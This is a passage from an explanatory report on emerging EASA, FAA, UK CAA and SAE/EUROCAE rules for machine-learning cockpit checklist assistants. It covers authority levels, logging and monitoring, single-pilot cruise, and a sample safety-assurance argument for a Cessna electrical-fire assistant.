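No authority has yet adopted a complete set of rules for a checklist assistant built with machine learning. EASA has gone furthest, publishing its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to reply to them in September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply those standards to individual areas of aviation, and EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes among those to amend.

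EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI. At level 0, a system processes information without any link to a decision. Level 1 covers assistance and would include a system that only found and displayed the right checklist. A system that moved switches under a pilot's oversight would be at level 2. Level 3 covers automated operation with little or no human intervention. The 2025 proposal does not include level 3, but a draft EASA concept paper from June 2026 covers it in an exploratory way and also adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI.

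EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI, including language models, for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. At its September event, EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion.

The FAA has a roadmap for AI but no AI-specific rules. Existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and limit the effects of failures. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for learned systems, but it needs new ways to show compliance. Until it has them, it is negotiating with each applicant over what evidence to provide. It wants developers to start with functions whose failure would be minor. The roadmap scheduled draft policy for late 2024 and papers on specific uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no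 date for the advisory circulars that would follow.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the three properties to a learned system at level A, the strictest level. Congress has not filled the gap, and an aircraft certification bill that a House committee approved in September has no AI-specific provisions, according to AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*.

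The UK CAA is at an earlier stage. Its strategy schedules reviews and the preparation of rulemaking for 2026 to 2028, and in 2026/27 it plans to map how aviation uses AI and identify gaps in the rules. The strategy also describes conventional software as "well-suited for tasks with clear rules and procedures", so a developer who wants a language model to run checklists would have to explain why conventional software is not enough.

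Two industry standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a standard that could connect these efforts. They have worked together on AI since 2019. Their document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, would give developers a recognised process for learning assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

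The first issue would cover only supervised learning in models that stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. For an airliner, that rules out any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. On a Cessna 172S, level C can be enough even for a function whose failure could be catastrophic, so the level limit might not be an obstacle. The limit on training methods would be, because developers usually train language models to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue.

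| Document | Status | Kinds of learning | Language models in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, comments closed | Supervised and unsupervised | Left for later |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not a rule | Fixed models first | Mentioned only as tools for engineers and reviewers |
| UK CAA strategy | Plan, not a rule | Emphasis on fixed models | Generative AI defined, no requirements set |
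| SAE International and EUROCAE, ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised, fixed, up to level C | In effect outside the first issue |

### Explanation, recording and monitoring

EASA wants users and authorities to have enough information, in a form that suits the situation, to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The FAA lists explainability as a research subject, and the UK strategy adopts government principles that include appropriate transparency. A developer might meet such a demand by publishing the conditions in which the system works, without asking the model to explain itself. That would be wise because models often leave out what influenced them. According to Ryan, one finalist in an EASA competition, a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial, is meant to give the crew traceable reasoning. An authority would need to test whether that reasoning matches how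 the system produces its advice.

The part of the AI Act that EASA's proposal is based on requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. EASA also suggests that authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need. An event log may leave out parts of a trace, so the rules for each area of aviation would have to require the log to include every command, reading and result.

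EASA wants operators to detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. The FAA would use its existing programme for finding safety problems in aircraft already flying. Such monitoring produces very little data on emergency checklists, because emergencies are rare. The imaginary fleet above would have a once-in-a-million-hours fire about three times a year, which is far too few to estimate a failure rate. Operators could learn more by regularly testing the system in simulated emergencies.

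Language models may be easier to approve for use on the ground. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. For example, engineers could check every monitor rule that a model drafts from a handbook. The FAA also sees potential for language models in writing and testing software, but warns that they can invent material.

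### One pilot in the cruise

The strongest commercial reason for a system that can do a crew member's job in running checklists is to fly with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone with more automation. Airbus has studied the idea for its A350 and Dassault for its Falcon 10X business jet. Supporters hope to cut costs and ease a shortage of pilots.

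In June 2025, EASA concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" to today's two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports that the agency cited automation's inability to check on a pilot's condition or to cope with a pilot who is incapacitated, tired or still groggy from sleep. EASA wants new cockpit technology before it considers single-pilot flights.

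The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union, welcomed the decision but expects manufacturers and airlines to keep pressing for smaller crews. Unions see using one pilot during cruise as a step towards flying with no pilots. They have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but EASA accepted much of their safety argument.

EASA found that nobody could yet show that one pilot with automation was as safe as two, not that a particular learned system had failed a checklist test. That sets a demanding standard for a learned assistant, because a second pilot also notices a colleague's confusion, questions odd instructions and looks at the switch after a callout. The FAA rejects the comparison between software and crew. Its roadmap says AI may perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot, because responsibility stays with the people who design and maintain the AI.

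### An assurance argument for the electrical fire

Even without settled rules, a developer could set out what an authority would have to believe before certifying a system. In an assistant for the Cessna fire, for example, hand-written software could run the checklist and block forbidden actions. A language model would only propose answers to the three remaining judgements: which checklist applies, whether the fire is out and whether the flight needs electrical power. The pilot could reject any proposal, and a separate recorder would log everything.

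The overall claim is that this aircraft is at least as safe with the assistant as without it. It depends on several smaller claims.

| Claim | Property | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored rules match the handbook | Intent | Engineers trace every rule to a step | The handbook may not fit the emergency |
| The monitor and recorder work as specified | Correctness | Conventional approval | Ordinary software faults |
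| The model can't reach the controls except through the monitor | Innocuity | Inspection of the wiring and attempts to get around it | A forgotten connection |
| The equipment keeps working during the procedure | Correctness | Tests with aircraft power off | Steps 1 and 2 cut the aircraft's electricity |
| The model picks the right checklist | Correctness | Thousands of varied test cases | Real emergencies may look different |
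| The model knows when the fire is out | Correctness | Trials with real and simulated fires | No independent reading |
| The pilot catches a wrong proposal | Correctness | Simulator trials with deliberate errors | The smoke may mislead both |
| The aircraft runs the version that the developer tested | Correctness | A fingerprint of the model and the software around it | An update that bypasses the check |

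An assistant that ran on the Cessna's electricity would lose power at step 2. The assistant and the sensors it relies on therefore need a separate battery, and the developer has to show that this battery won't start a fire.

The weakest point is the model's judgement that the fire is out, because the monitor has no independent reading to check it against. If the model is wrong, the monitor will still let the vents open and the power return, as long as these steps happen in the correct order.

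Testing supports this part of the argument less well than the others. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, the developer would have to test the model on about 3,000 fires that resemble real ones, including insulation smouldering out of sight. If the pilot caught nine in ten of the model's errors, an error rate of one in 100 would give the same protection, and about 300 fires would be enough. But the pilot is likely to misjudge the same cases as the model.

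A heat sensor near the wiring would strengthen the argument more than a better language model, because the monitor could then check the model's answer. The developer could also leave the judgement to the pilot, who makes it today. The model would then only find the page and perhaps advise on whether to restore power, and this smaller role would be much easier to approve.

The FAA also asks why, if a learned system has a guaranteed-safe backup, the backup shouldn't be the primary system. The developer has no good answer for steps 1 to 7 of the electrical fire checklist, because the hand-written part can carry out all of them once somebody has chosen the checklist.
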